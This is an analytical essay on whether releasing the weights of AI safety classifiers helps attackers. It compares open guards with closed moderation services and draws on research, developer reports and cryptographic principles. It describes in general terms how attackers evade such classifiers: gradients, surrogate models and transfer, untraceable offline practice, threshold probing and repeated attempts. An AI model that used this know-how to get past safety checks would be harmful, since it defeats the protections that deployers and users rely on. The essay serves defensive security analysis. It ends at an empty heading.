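# Whether publishing safety classifier weights materially helps attackers

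## What a safety classifier is, and what its weights give an attacker

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or response as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Companies that build products on large language models run one alongside the main model to block requests and answers, such as those about weapon-making or self-harm, that the main model might let through. A company or individual that runs a classifier this way is its deployer.

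Some developers release open guards, which are classifiers with downloadable weights. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who downloads them can run and study a full copy of the classifier. Other developers offer closed moderation services, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders reach the classifier only through an interface, either alone or built into a product such as ChatGPT.

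A safety classifier with published weights saves small deployers from having to train their own. People who want to get disallowed content past the classifier can download the same weights, and the dispute is over how much this helps them.

### How a score becomes a block

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes safety classifiers as filters wrapped around the main model. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. A system can use either or both. A transcript classifier checks the prompt and answer together, so it can settle cases where either one alone would be ambiguous.

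The usual output is a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer sets a threshold. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study of layered defences, write the rule down for a system with a check on each side. Call the prompt q and the main model's answer m(q). The user receives the answer only if

f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r

where f_q and f_r are the scores from the input and output classifiers and t_q and t_r are the two thresholds. If either score is too high, the user gets a refusal or an empty reply.

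A low threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests. To compare classifiers fairly, McKenzie and colleagues set every threshold so that the system refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they consider impractically high for most applications. NVIDIA reports that its own open guard model wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the items in three test sets that the company assumed were entirely harmless. The tests differ, but a deployer who wants error rates like NVIDIA's will probably need a more lenient threshold than the experiment used.

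Deployers also have different needs, so *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image classifier of that name, criticizes guards that return only a safe-or-unsafe verdict and can't be adjusted. Closed services tend to let deployers adjust the filtering too. Microsoft grades content about hate, sex, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the deployer picks the level at which filtering starts. OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag with a score for each category and leaves the decision to the deployer's application. In all these designs the deployer sets the threshold, so downloading an open guard doesn't reveal the threshold a particular deployer uses.

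Classifiers also differ in when they score a response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces an open guard that scores a response token by token, and reports that several earlier open guards judge only the complete response. OpenAI's scores likewise arrive only when the full answer is ready, so a deployer who displays text as the model produces it may already have shown the harmful part.

### Fixed policies and supplied policies

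An older kind of classifier has its policy fixed during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the developer trains the classifier on those labels. The classifier is never given the policy text, so the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes.

The newer kind takes the policy as an input alongside the content. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies a written policy, and the model produces a chain of reasoning and then a verdict. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which the deployer asks a single yes-or-no question in plain language ("Does this content promote physical violence?") and the model returns a score. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard,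 and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power.

An attacker who has the weights of a fixed-policy guard has, in effect, the policy that the deployer enforces. A policy-taking guard receives its policy as a separate input, so an attacker who has only the weights must guess the policy's wording. A deployer loses most of that protection by copying a sample policy from the public documentation.

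### The main classifiers in late 2026

Among the open guards:

- Meta released Llama Guard 4, which checks text and images, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small models that label prompts as benign or malicious, on 29 April 2025, the date given by Hugging Face (2025), a site that hosts model downloads.
- Google released ShieldGemma, for text, in 2024, and Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025), in *Safer and Multimodal*, announced ShieldGemma 2, for images, on 12 March 2025.
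- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes, on 29 October 2025.
- IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1, which applies preset or user-written criteria, on 29 April 2026, going by the model directory LLM Reference.
- NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which labels prompt and response separately, on 1 June 2026, as NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) records.
- Mistral released Shieldstral, for text and images, on 4 August 2026.
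- HaloGuard 2.0, the token-by-token guard, also dates from 2026.

Any developer can sign up to use two closed services, one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft. OpenAI's Moderation API is free up to a rate limit and has a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the API still used the 26 September 2024 model in June 2026. Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, which it now calls Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. It includes Prompt Shields, which detects attempts to subvert a model's instructions. Microsoft previewed Prompt Shields in March 2024 and later made it generally available.

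Other closed classifiers are available only as part of a product. OpenAI has an internal one called Safety Reasoner, and the downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard uses the same approach. McKenzie and colleagues note that by 2025 Anthropic was guarding Claude Opus 4 with its own layered system.

### What the weights add

An attacker here is trying to find an evading input, meaning disallowed content altered so that the safety classifier passes it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the verdict or whether the input is blocked. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute how each change to the input affects the verdict. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, treats black-box and white-box evasion separately.

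Deployed systems often reveal some information about why a request was blocked. Microsoft's service returns an error that names the category that triggered the block. McKenzie and colleagues found that users of Claude Opus 4 could infer whether the input check, the model or the output check had stopped a request. How much the weights help an attacker therefore depends on how much the interface already reveals.

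Exact scores are the simplest thing an attacker gains from the weights. They show which of two blocked attempts came closer to passing, which a refusal alone does not. The scores alone add little against a service like OpenAI's Moderation API, which already gives category scores to anyone with an account, but they add more against a product that only refuses.

Gradients are a bigger change, because no ordinary interface supplies them. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each part of the input's numerical form would move the score. The attacker can compute the whole list with one forward and one backward pass through the model, instead of testing each change separately.

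An attacker who has the weights can also test inputs privately, as many times as they like. A closed service can limit queries, log them and act against whoever sent them. OpenAI, for example, suggests that developers use its flags for "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content". No one can impose these controls on a copy running on the attacker's own machine. The smaller guard models also run on inexpensive hardware. Mistral says that Shieldstral runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and the smaller Llama Prompt Guard 2 model has only 22 million parameters.

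Many open guards are retrained versions of public general-purpose models. NVIDIA made its guard from Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, and OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from its own gpt-oss models. Someone with both sets of weights can run the guard and its base model on the same inputs and isolate what the safety training changed. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger guard labelled 46.3% of test items correctly under every policy supplied, against 32.5% for its base model, so the training did change its behaviour. These accuracy figures do not show whether knowing the difference makes evasion any easier.

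Finally, a developer cannot recall published weights. The owner of a closed service can replace its model overnight, so that an input that evaded the old model no longer works. Microsoft says it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new types of attack appear. The developer of an open guard can publish a better version, but deployers who keep the old one are still running the same model the attacker has. This advantage of closed services is easy to overrate. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, but its September 2024 model was still in place twenty months later. Deployers of open guards can also make their copy differ from the published one by training it further, as Meta recommends doing for Llama Prompt Guard 2 with data from the deployer's own application.

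### What would count as material help

If attackers without the weights succeed as often as attackers with them, the weights have added nothing, even if the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is high. A high rate alone therefore does not show that publication was a mistake.

The quantity that matters is marginal uplift: what the weights add to an attacker's success, or save in cost, over what was possible without them. There are two ways to put a number on it. At an equal budget B, it is a difference in success rates:

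uplift = success with the weights at B − success without the weights at B

For an equal success rate s, it is a ratio of costs:

cost ratio = cost of reaching s without the weights ÷ cost of reaching s with them

The budget has to include everything the attacker uses, such as queries, computing time, labour and replacement accounts. In an invented example that shows both measures, an attacker tries to get 100 disallowed prompts past a classifier. The results at two budgets are as follows.

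| Budget (invented) | Prompts passed without the weights | Prompts passed with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 20 | 45 |
| $1,000 | 45 | 60 |

The uplift depends on the attacker's budget. At $1,000, having the weights raises the share of prompts that get through from 45% to 60%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. At $250, the uplift is 25 points. Getting 45 prompts through costs $1,000 without the weights and $250 with them, a cost ratio of 4.

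The cost ratio can be large even when the uplift is small. If the attacker without the weights had already passed 98 prompts for $1,000, the uplift at that budget could not exceed 2 points, however sophisticated the white-box method. A large cost ratio also may not matter. Cutting the cost from $40 to $4 is a tenfold saving, but it would change few attackers' plans. Help is material when the uplift is big enough to change who succeeds or how much gets through.

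Success rates also depend on what counts as success. McKenzie and colleagues count only answers that a grading model rates as maximally harmful, and they treat a prompt as broken if any of several tries works, up to 40 for one of their methods. Their percentages are not comparable with those from a study that counts every input a classifier passes, whether or not the answer is harmful.

### Help against what

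"Do the weights help attackers?" runs together three questions, and the answers may well differ.

One question is how much the weights help against the published classifier itself. If a deployer downloads Llama Guard 4 and runs it unchanged, the attacker's copy is identical to the target, and the attacker gets the full benefit of having the weights. The attacker still can't see the deployer's threshold or any policy or extra training the deployer has added, and may not know that this deployer uses Llama Guard 4 at all.

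Open weights help less directly against closed services, because the attacker does not hold the target's weights. The attacker can use the open guard only as a surrogate, a model to practise on in place of the real target. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that an input developed to evade one model also evades another. This is most worrying when the open guard closely resembles the closed one. On an OpenAI test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the company's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, but similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar weaknesses, because two classifiers can be right equally often and fail on quite different inputs. An attacker without an open guard can also try model extraction, which means training an imitation of the closed model from its answers to many queries. Uplift against a closed service is therefore whatever the open guard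 adds beyond extraction and direct probing.

Another kind of help is help in obtaining a harmful answer, which is presumably the attacker's goal. For that, the prompt must get past the input check, the main model must comply despite being trained to refuse, and any output check must pass the answer. Suppose that in the invented example the main model gives a harmful answer to one in five of the prompts that get through, and that there is no output check. At $1,000 the attacker obtains 9 harmful answers without the weights and 12 with them, so the uplift shrinks from 15 points to 3. The cost ratio is still 4 if the main model complies equally often in both cases. It may not, because a change that gets a prompt past the classifier can also garble it for the main model.

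## The case for keeping the weights private

The case for keeping classifier weights private is that publishing them takes away much of an owner's ability to notice an attack, slow it down, and fix the weakness. This argument does not depend on closed classifiers being hard to beat.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune that publishing the gpt-oss-safeguard models "can help attackers as well as defenders" and would make it easier to find ways past "the classifiers and other similar safeguards" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). He did not estimate how much easier. His concern covers closed safeguards that resemble the published models as well as the models themselves. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in the same article that determined attackers would probably succeed anyway, which implies that publication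 would help them only a little.

### Attempts that leave no trace

An attacker who has access only to a closed service must test attacks where its owner can see them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company uses this to defend against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers block requests and answers in real time. Slower, more powerful classifiers then check the traffic for signs of jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across a whole domain, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

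When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. Training on machine-made variations of the earlier half of the prompts cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available for at most one day in every five to ten.

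Anthropic can respond to an attempted attack only if it learns of it, through its logs or a tip. When someone practises on a downloaded classifier, the failed attempts that could have trained the next version stay on the attacker's machine. Practising offline also leaves no record on the attacker's account. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its Astra model, that it refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. An attacker who has already developed a working input offline gives OpenAI less reason to put their account in that group.

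An attacker who practices privately on published weights can hide the search for a working attack, but must still use it on the real system, where the owner may detect it. Anthropic assumes that a would-be weapon-maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the slower classifiers time to detect the attempt. It admits that its protection is lower where a little guidance is enough. McKenzie and colleagues report that an attack prepared on a stand-in sent only 40 queries to the real target. They judge that monitoring would be less likely to catch such an attack, though they did not run a monitoring system to test this. The argument that private practice leaves no trace is therefore strongest when the attacker wants one answer and the owner watches closely. Publishing the weights would not make attacks harder to detect for a small company that keeps no logs, since it would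 have missed the attempts anyway.

Anthropic has also estimated how long it takes to evade its classifiers without the weights. In a public challenge on an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Measuring how much the weights would help also requires knowing how long equally skilled people would take with them, and Anthropic has not released the weights.

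### One weakness, many deployers

An attacker can use a private copy of an open guard to find an input that evades it, then try that input against every deployer that runs the guard unchanged. If the input works on all of them, the cost of the search is spread across the targets. As a hypothetical example, a $2,000 search is expensive for attacking one customer-service chatbot, but for fifty it comes to $40 each. The attacker doesn't need to know which companies use the guard, because trying a finished input on the wrong product wastes only a query or two.

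A weakness in a closed service such as OpenAI's Moderation API also affects every application that relies on it. The problem is milder, though, because OpenAI can fix the weakness once for all of them, while each deployer of an open guard has to install a fix itself.

An input that gets past the classifier in one deployment is more likely to work in others that are set up similarly. A deployer with a stricter threshold, its own written policy or a further-trained copy may block it. The argument for keeping the weights private is therefore strongest for deployers who download a classifier and use it unchanged. These are likely to be the small teams for whom a free classifier is most useful.

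### A release that cannot be withdrawn

A developer can publish private weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published, so waiting has some value if nobody is sure how much the weights help attackers. Attack methods also improve. Even if a classifier withstands every method known at release, attackers will be able to try newer methods on their full copy of the weights.

Weaknesses are also harder to fix when the weights are public. When Anthropic retrains a closed classifier, attackers have to start probing again from outside, whereas they can download the retrained version of an open one. If the new version is retrained from the old one, attackers could use the old one to start developing attacks before the new one is released.

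The argument for withholding the weights of powerful general-purpose models applies only partly to safety classifiers. Google DeepMind (2025) warns, in an update to its safety framework, that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". That warning concerns the main model, which produces the harmful answers and which its owner no longer controls once the weights are out. Someone who downloads Llama Guard 4 can strip or alter only their own copy, while the copy protecting a deployer's product keeps running. The release can't be undone, but if the classifier stops being a useful barrier, the deployer can end its exposure by switching to a different one.

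### Relatives that guard closed products

The most specific advice against publication comes from McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They recommend tightly controlling access to the parts of a safeguard system and "not exposing them or close siblings through open-weight releases or moderation APIs". They are concerned that attacks developed on one system can work on another. In their tests, an attack developed on a stand-in got harmful answers from a separate target for a third of the requests.

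A company that followed this advice in full would keep its weights private and also withdraw any public moderation service that resembles its internal one, because such a service lets outsiders query a classifier separately from the product it protects. The advice is meant for companies that guard a closed product against catastrophic misuse. It doesn't apply to a developer that publishes a safety classifier but has no such product, since that developer has no similar private classifier to protect.

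McKenzie and colleagues also describe how a company can help protect a private classifier when similar ones are public. It can train the classifier on proprietary data, or start from a base model it has never published, so that the classifier differs from anything an attacker could practise on. This weakens the case for withholding the weights of every classifier, because a company could publish one and protect its own product with another. Building and maintaining two classifiers would cost the company more, however.

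OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the same approach as the company's internal Safety Reasoner. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the two by F1, a score that falls when a classifier misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (open) | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (open) | 82.9% | 79.9% |
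| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general-purpose) | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The open guards and the internal one, Safety Reasoner, are never more than 2 points apart. This is weak evidence that they are related, because any group of competent models would be expected to score this closely. On ToxicChat, the score nearest to Safety Reasoner's comes from gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not build as a safety classifier. The guards' shared approach is a better reason for concern than their similar scores.

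Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the release could in theory make OpenAI's main models easier to attack. He thought the company probably considered the risk low, because it has other safeguards, including people who continually test its defences.

### What developers say about withholding details

If companies with closed classifiers believed that secrecy protected them, they would probably say so in their safety documents. Anthropic comes closest to saying so. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promises to publish key materials about its deployments "with sensitive information removed", and it redacted the public copy of its 2025 safeguards report. It explains that the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, unfinished analyses and "information that could enable threat actors".

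That last phrase may refer to classifier design, but the report is about weapons, and Anthropic separately marks the details of its threat models as internal only. The missing passages could therefore be as much about how someone would build a weapon as about how the classifiers work.

Anthropic also shares a fair amount about its classifiers without publishing the weights. It reports what share of several test sets they block, how fast it can retrain them, and that the classifiers in production are smaller than the ones outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic says it hopes the detailed report will help others build similar protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mentions other companies that now run classifiers against bioweapon requests. A developer can evidently share an approach without sharing weights, at least with companies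 that can afford to train their own classifier.

OpenAI says less. *Path to Astra* outlines the company's layers of defence: a model trained to refuse, classifiers around it, detection after the fact, and a 24-hour response team. It does not describe the classifiers' design or give a security reason for leaving it out. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used activation classifiers, which read the main model's internal numbers as it works, whereas an ordinary guard reads only text. An outsider who obtained such a classifier could not run it without the closed model it reads from, so the weights alone would be far less useful for practising attacks in private.

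Google says even less about its classifiers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company still deploys mitigations against weapons and cyber misuse as a precaution, although the model did not reach the capability levels that would require them. The sections on those two risks do not describe the mitigations. Google has cited security as a reason for withholding other information. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company declines to name its main training datasets "for security reasons", arguing that the details could help people poison the data or attack its privacy.

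The explicit statements give only modest support for keeping the weights private. A company may leave a classifier's design out of a report because competitors would copy it or because few readers would want it, and Anthropic lists proprietary information alongside information that could help attackers.

### A measured case of hiding a defence

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) quantifies the value of keeping a far smaller secret than a set of weights. It measures what a defender loses by revealing whether its model was built or trained to resist inputs altered to fool it.

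Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on models that sort pictures into categories. The attacker cannot see the target's weights or practise on it, so it uses a surrogate model to alter a picture slightly and then submits the result to the target. It must choose between an ordinary surrogate and a hardened one. The study used 181 models, 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets, and two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, with 10 categories, and ImageNet, with 1,000. The table gives the share of pictures that the targets got wrong, averaged over the nine attacks. The hardened surrogate in the table is the least robust of the three they tried.

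| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% |

Attackers do better in every comparison when the surrogate matches the target. The advantage is very large against ordinary targets. Hardened targets are the better comparison for a classifier that someone has tried to protect, and against them matching adds only 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet. When the baseline is one of the other hardened surrogates, the gain is at most 6.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.68 on ImageNet.

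These averages include some weak attacks that no sensible attacker would choose. With the best attack available, having access to a hardened surrogate adds 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. This comparison is probably more relevant to open guards, because publishing a guard gives attackers a suitable model to practise on. But Fenaux and colleagues tested surrogates across the range of robustness and found that the more robust ones were not consistently better for attacking other hardened models. If text classifiers behave the same way, keeping one guard private will achieve little while others like it remain free to download.

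The value of secrecy itself comes from a game with two versions. In one, the defender hides its choice, so both sides choose blind (a Nash game). In the other, the defender's choice is public and the attacker responds to it (a Stackelberg game). The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
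| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

With a public choice, the defender should harden its model. The attacker then matches it and gets 36.41. With a hidden choice, the defender can do slightly better by picking an ordinary model with some probability p, set so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

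This gives p ≈ 0.215 and a payoff of 36.07. Hiding the choice has saved the defender 0.34 of a point.

The nine attacks and two image datasets make 18 such games. Disclosure helps the attacker in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and makes no difference in the other seven. When the attacker can also choose the best attack, disclosure gains them nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that obscurity can benefit a defender, and treat the result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security.

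The effect favors secrecy but is tiny. Weights reveal far more than whether a model has been hardened, so the small numbers don't limit how much an attacker could gain from them. Changing pixels is also different from rewriting a request that must still make sense to a language model. To get the 0.18-point benefit, the defender has to randomly use the unhardened model about 12% of the time, which few deployers of a safety classifier would accept.

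## The case that security should not rest on secrecy

In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, a defender gained slightly by hiding how it had built its model. Cryptographers have warned for more than a century against relying on secrecy of this kind, because a secret design tends to leak and is then hard to replace. By their reasoning, a safety classifier should keep working after attackers have studied it. But a cipher still has its secret key when its design becomes public, and a classifier has no obvious equivalent.

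### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. A key is a short piece of information, such as a word, that selects one of the many ways the system can scramble a message.

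Kerckhoffs was objecting to the code dictionaries the French army then used. Everyone who sent coded messages needed a copy, and the enemy could capture one in any battle. The army would then have to replace every dictionary, whereas officers whose key word was compromised only had to agree on another. By "secret" he meant the tables, dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key.

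Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a weaker cipher would do. They argued that field orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, and that officers can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message sent with the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but thought it a mistake to count on officers doing so during a long campaign. Deployers who never update a downloaded safety classifier have much the same problem.

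Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made the rule an assumption of his mathematical theory: "the enemy knows the system being used". He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, since users should expect the enemy to work out any system eventually. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key. The intended reader knows which key the sender chose, and the code-breaker doesn't. If the family has only one transformation, both have the same information and the system "has no secrecy".

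### The rule in machine learning

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs made to cause a model to err. It advises anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker has "complete knowledge of the inner workings of the defense". A defence that survives such white-box attacks should also survive black-box attacks, made without that knowledge, but surviving black-box attacks doesn't show that it would survive white-box ones.

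Critics of relying on secrecy cite gradient masking, where a defence makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks that follow gradients then fail, so the defence looks strong. But researchers showed that an attacker who knows about the defence can recover the missing information by querying the model, which means the defence hid the weaknesses without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven published defences and proposes that future tests should, at a minimum, let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model, but not necessarily see its weights.

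Testing a defence as if the attacker had a copy doesn't require giving the attacker one. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online reference article, quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who wrote in 2009 that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret", and that there is nothing wrong with hiding a design that would be secure anyway. When the British attacked the German Enigma cipher machine, one obstacle was not knowing how its keyboard was wired to its rotors.

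A company can follow Bellovin's advice by attacking its own classifier with full access to the weights and fixing the weaknesses it finds, while still keeping the weights private. Kerckhoffs's second requirement alone therefore gives no reason to publish. But he went further elsewhere in the article. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy, and he thought officers would keep making blunders until they had learned how code-breakers work.

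The better argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the developer's claims. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* notes that cryptographers generally dismiss claims about a cipher whose details are secret, because no one independent has analysed it. A deployer can have anyone test an open classifier against worst-case attacks, but with a closed service has to trust tests run by the owner or by outsiders the owner has approved. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, warns that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. An owner who relies on keeping the weights private may well skip the white-box tests that would show how weak the classifier is.

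### The missing key

Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement often forget the part of the third about replacing the key. Replacing the key is the hard part for a safety classifier, because the weights are both the mechanism and the only large secret. Once they are public, a guard with a fixed policy and a known threshold is like Shannon's system with a single key, because the attacker can compute every verdict the deployer will get.

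Private weights make a poor key because they do badly on both conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for anything a defender keeps secret. First, the defender must have an efficient way to generate a new secret if the old one leaks, but replacing weights means retraining. Second, an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret, but every verdict reveals some information about the weights, which is what makes model extraction possible.

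Retraining a classifier also replaces less than changing a key does. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, so whatever the enemy learned about the old key is useless. A retrained classifier enforces the same policy as its predecessor, so it has to give mostly the same verdicts. It may well repeat some of the same mistakes, particularly if the developer started from the same base model and used similar training data.

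This objection weakens both sides, because private weights are a secret that is slow to replace and leaks with use, and publishing them leaves the classifier with no secret except what the deployer adds. A classifier would not need a secret if it blocked disallowed content even from people who had studied its weights. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that few defences had withstood attacks designed against them. Their evidence came largely from image models, but no developer seems to have shown that a current safety classifier for text does better.

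Closed safeguards aren't obviously robust either. Trager told Nolan that he and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers around 95% of the time. He gave no details, so the figure is hard to assess. If it is right, publishing the weights could raise the success rate of someone who knows the method by at most about 5 percentage points. It could still help people who don't know the method, or reduce the effort an attack takes.

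### What a deployer could keep secret

A deployer who runs a public guard can still add its own secrets. The simplest is the threshold, which the deployer can change in seconds but an attacker can discover very easily. An attacker who scores inputs on a private copy and watches which ones the deployer blocks can halve the range of possible thresholds with each query, so ten queries would narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. Many attackers wouldn't need to find the threshold, because an input with a very low score passes under any threshold that lets normal traffic through.

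The choice of guard is also a secret. Shannon pointed out that a code-breaker who doesn't know which type of cipher the enemy is using can treat the type as part of the key. By the same reasoning, a deployer who might be running any of eight equally likely guards has a three-bit key, while modern encryption uses keys of 128 bits or more. Even a large number of possible keys isn't enough if the output reveals the key. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), yet Shannon calculated that around 30 letters of intercepted English text would usually leave only one solution.

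A private written policy looks more promising. Deployers who use a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard can rewrite the policy without retraining, so it meets the first condition from Carlini and colleagues. It is less clear how well it meets the second, because deployers have to tell users roughly what they forbid, and most policies on weapons or self-harm will overlap a great deal. Nolan also reports that access to the weights makes it easier to develop inputs that make the classifier ignore its policy. A secret policy would give little protection against an input that worked under any policy.

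#### Private fine-tuning

Deployers can fine-tune a downloaded guard, which means training it further on their own data. This changes the weights, so the attacker's copy is only similar to the target. How much this protects the deployer depends on how many evading inputs developed on the public version still work on the private one. The cleanest test would be to develop inputs on a published guard and try them on copies that deployers had fine-tuned with different kinds and amounts of data.

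In image experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, attacks prepared on one ordinary model worked well on other ordinary models but barely affected hardened ones. If text guards behave the same way, slight fine-tuning probably leaves many weaknesses in place, and fine-tuning on examples of attacks may protect a deployer much better than fine-tuning on ordinary traffic from its own application.

Anthropic's retraining experiment supports this, since training on variations of earlier jailbreaks blocked most of the later jailbreaks that had worked on the old system. But people had written those later jailbreaks against the old system and had no chance to adapt them to the retrained one. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptation to be of very limited value. The result shows that retraining can stop existing attacks, which helps against someone who found an input that evades the public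 guard but lacks the time or ability to adapt it. A more patient attacker could start with the public guard and query the private one to correct for the difference.

#### Keys built into the classifier

Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) rearranged the pixels of every image in a secret order, both when training the classifier and when using it. An attacker could know the design and the training data and could see the classifier's decisions, but didn't know the order. Taran and colleagues found the defence effective against two well-known attacks in tests on 1,000 images from each of two simple collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

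The protection depends on the attacker not seeing the classifier's inner workings. Taran and colleagues say that someone who could see the rearranged image would easily discover the key, so they assume that the classifier runs on protected servers or special chips. They exclude white-box attackers from their claims because they believe no system can be secure without some secret. Their claims therefore don't cover a system whose details are all published, but they do fit a deployer who downloads a public design and keeps its own trained version private.

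Later work tested keyed defences against attackers who adapt. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) considers an attacker who guesses the key, one who works against 30 possible keys at once, and one who trains a substitute model with their own key. It reports that finding a key close to the real one isn't easy, but an attacker doesn't need the key if inputs developed without it work anyway. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence it builds on, and that this defence was difficult to train on large image collections. It describes attack methods in general as ahead of defences, and proposes using several secret keys instead of one.

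Text guards would be harder to protect this way. Taran and colleagues give each classifier its own key, which already makes training more complicated than sharing one public model. A guard built from a pretrained language model relies on what it learned from ordinary word order, so a deployer who scrambled its input would probably have to retrain it extensively, which few small deployers are likely to do.

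#### Fresh randomness

A defence can also make a new random choice for every input, such as which of several guards will check it. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker knows the odds. They reject a defence that adds the same random numbers to every output, because an attacker could work out those numbers by comparing the expected output with the real one.

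Randomness is weakest against people who can try again. Suppose a randomised check blocks a certain input with probability r each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − rⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. The deployer therefore needs to limit attempts or notice repeated failures, in addition to running the classifier. Publishing the weights doesn't remove that control, because the attacker still has to make these attempts on the deployer's system.

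### When disclosure helps defenders

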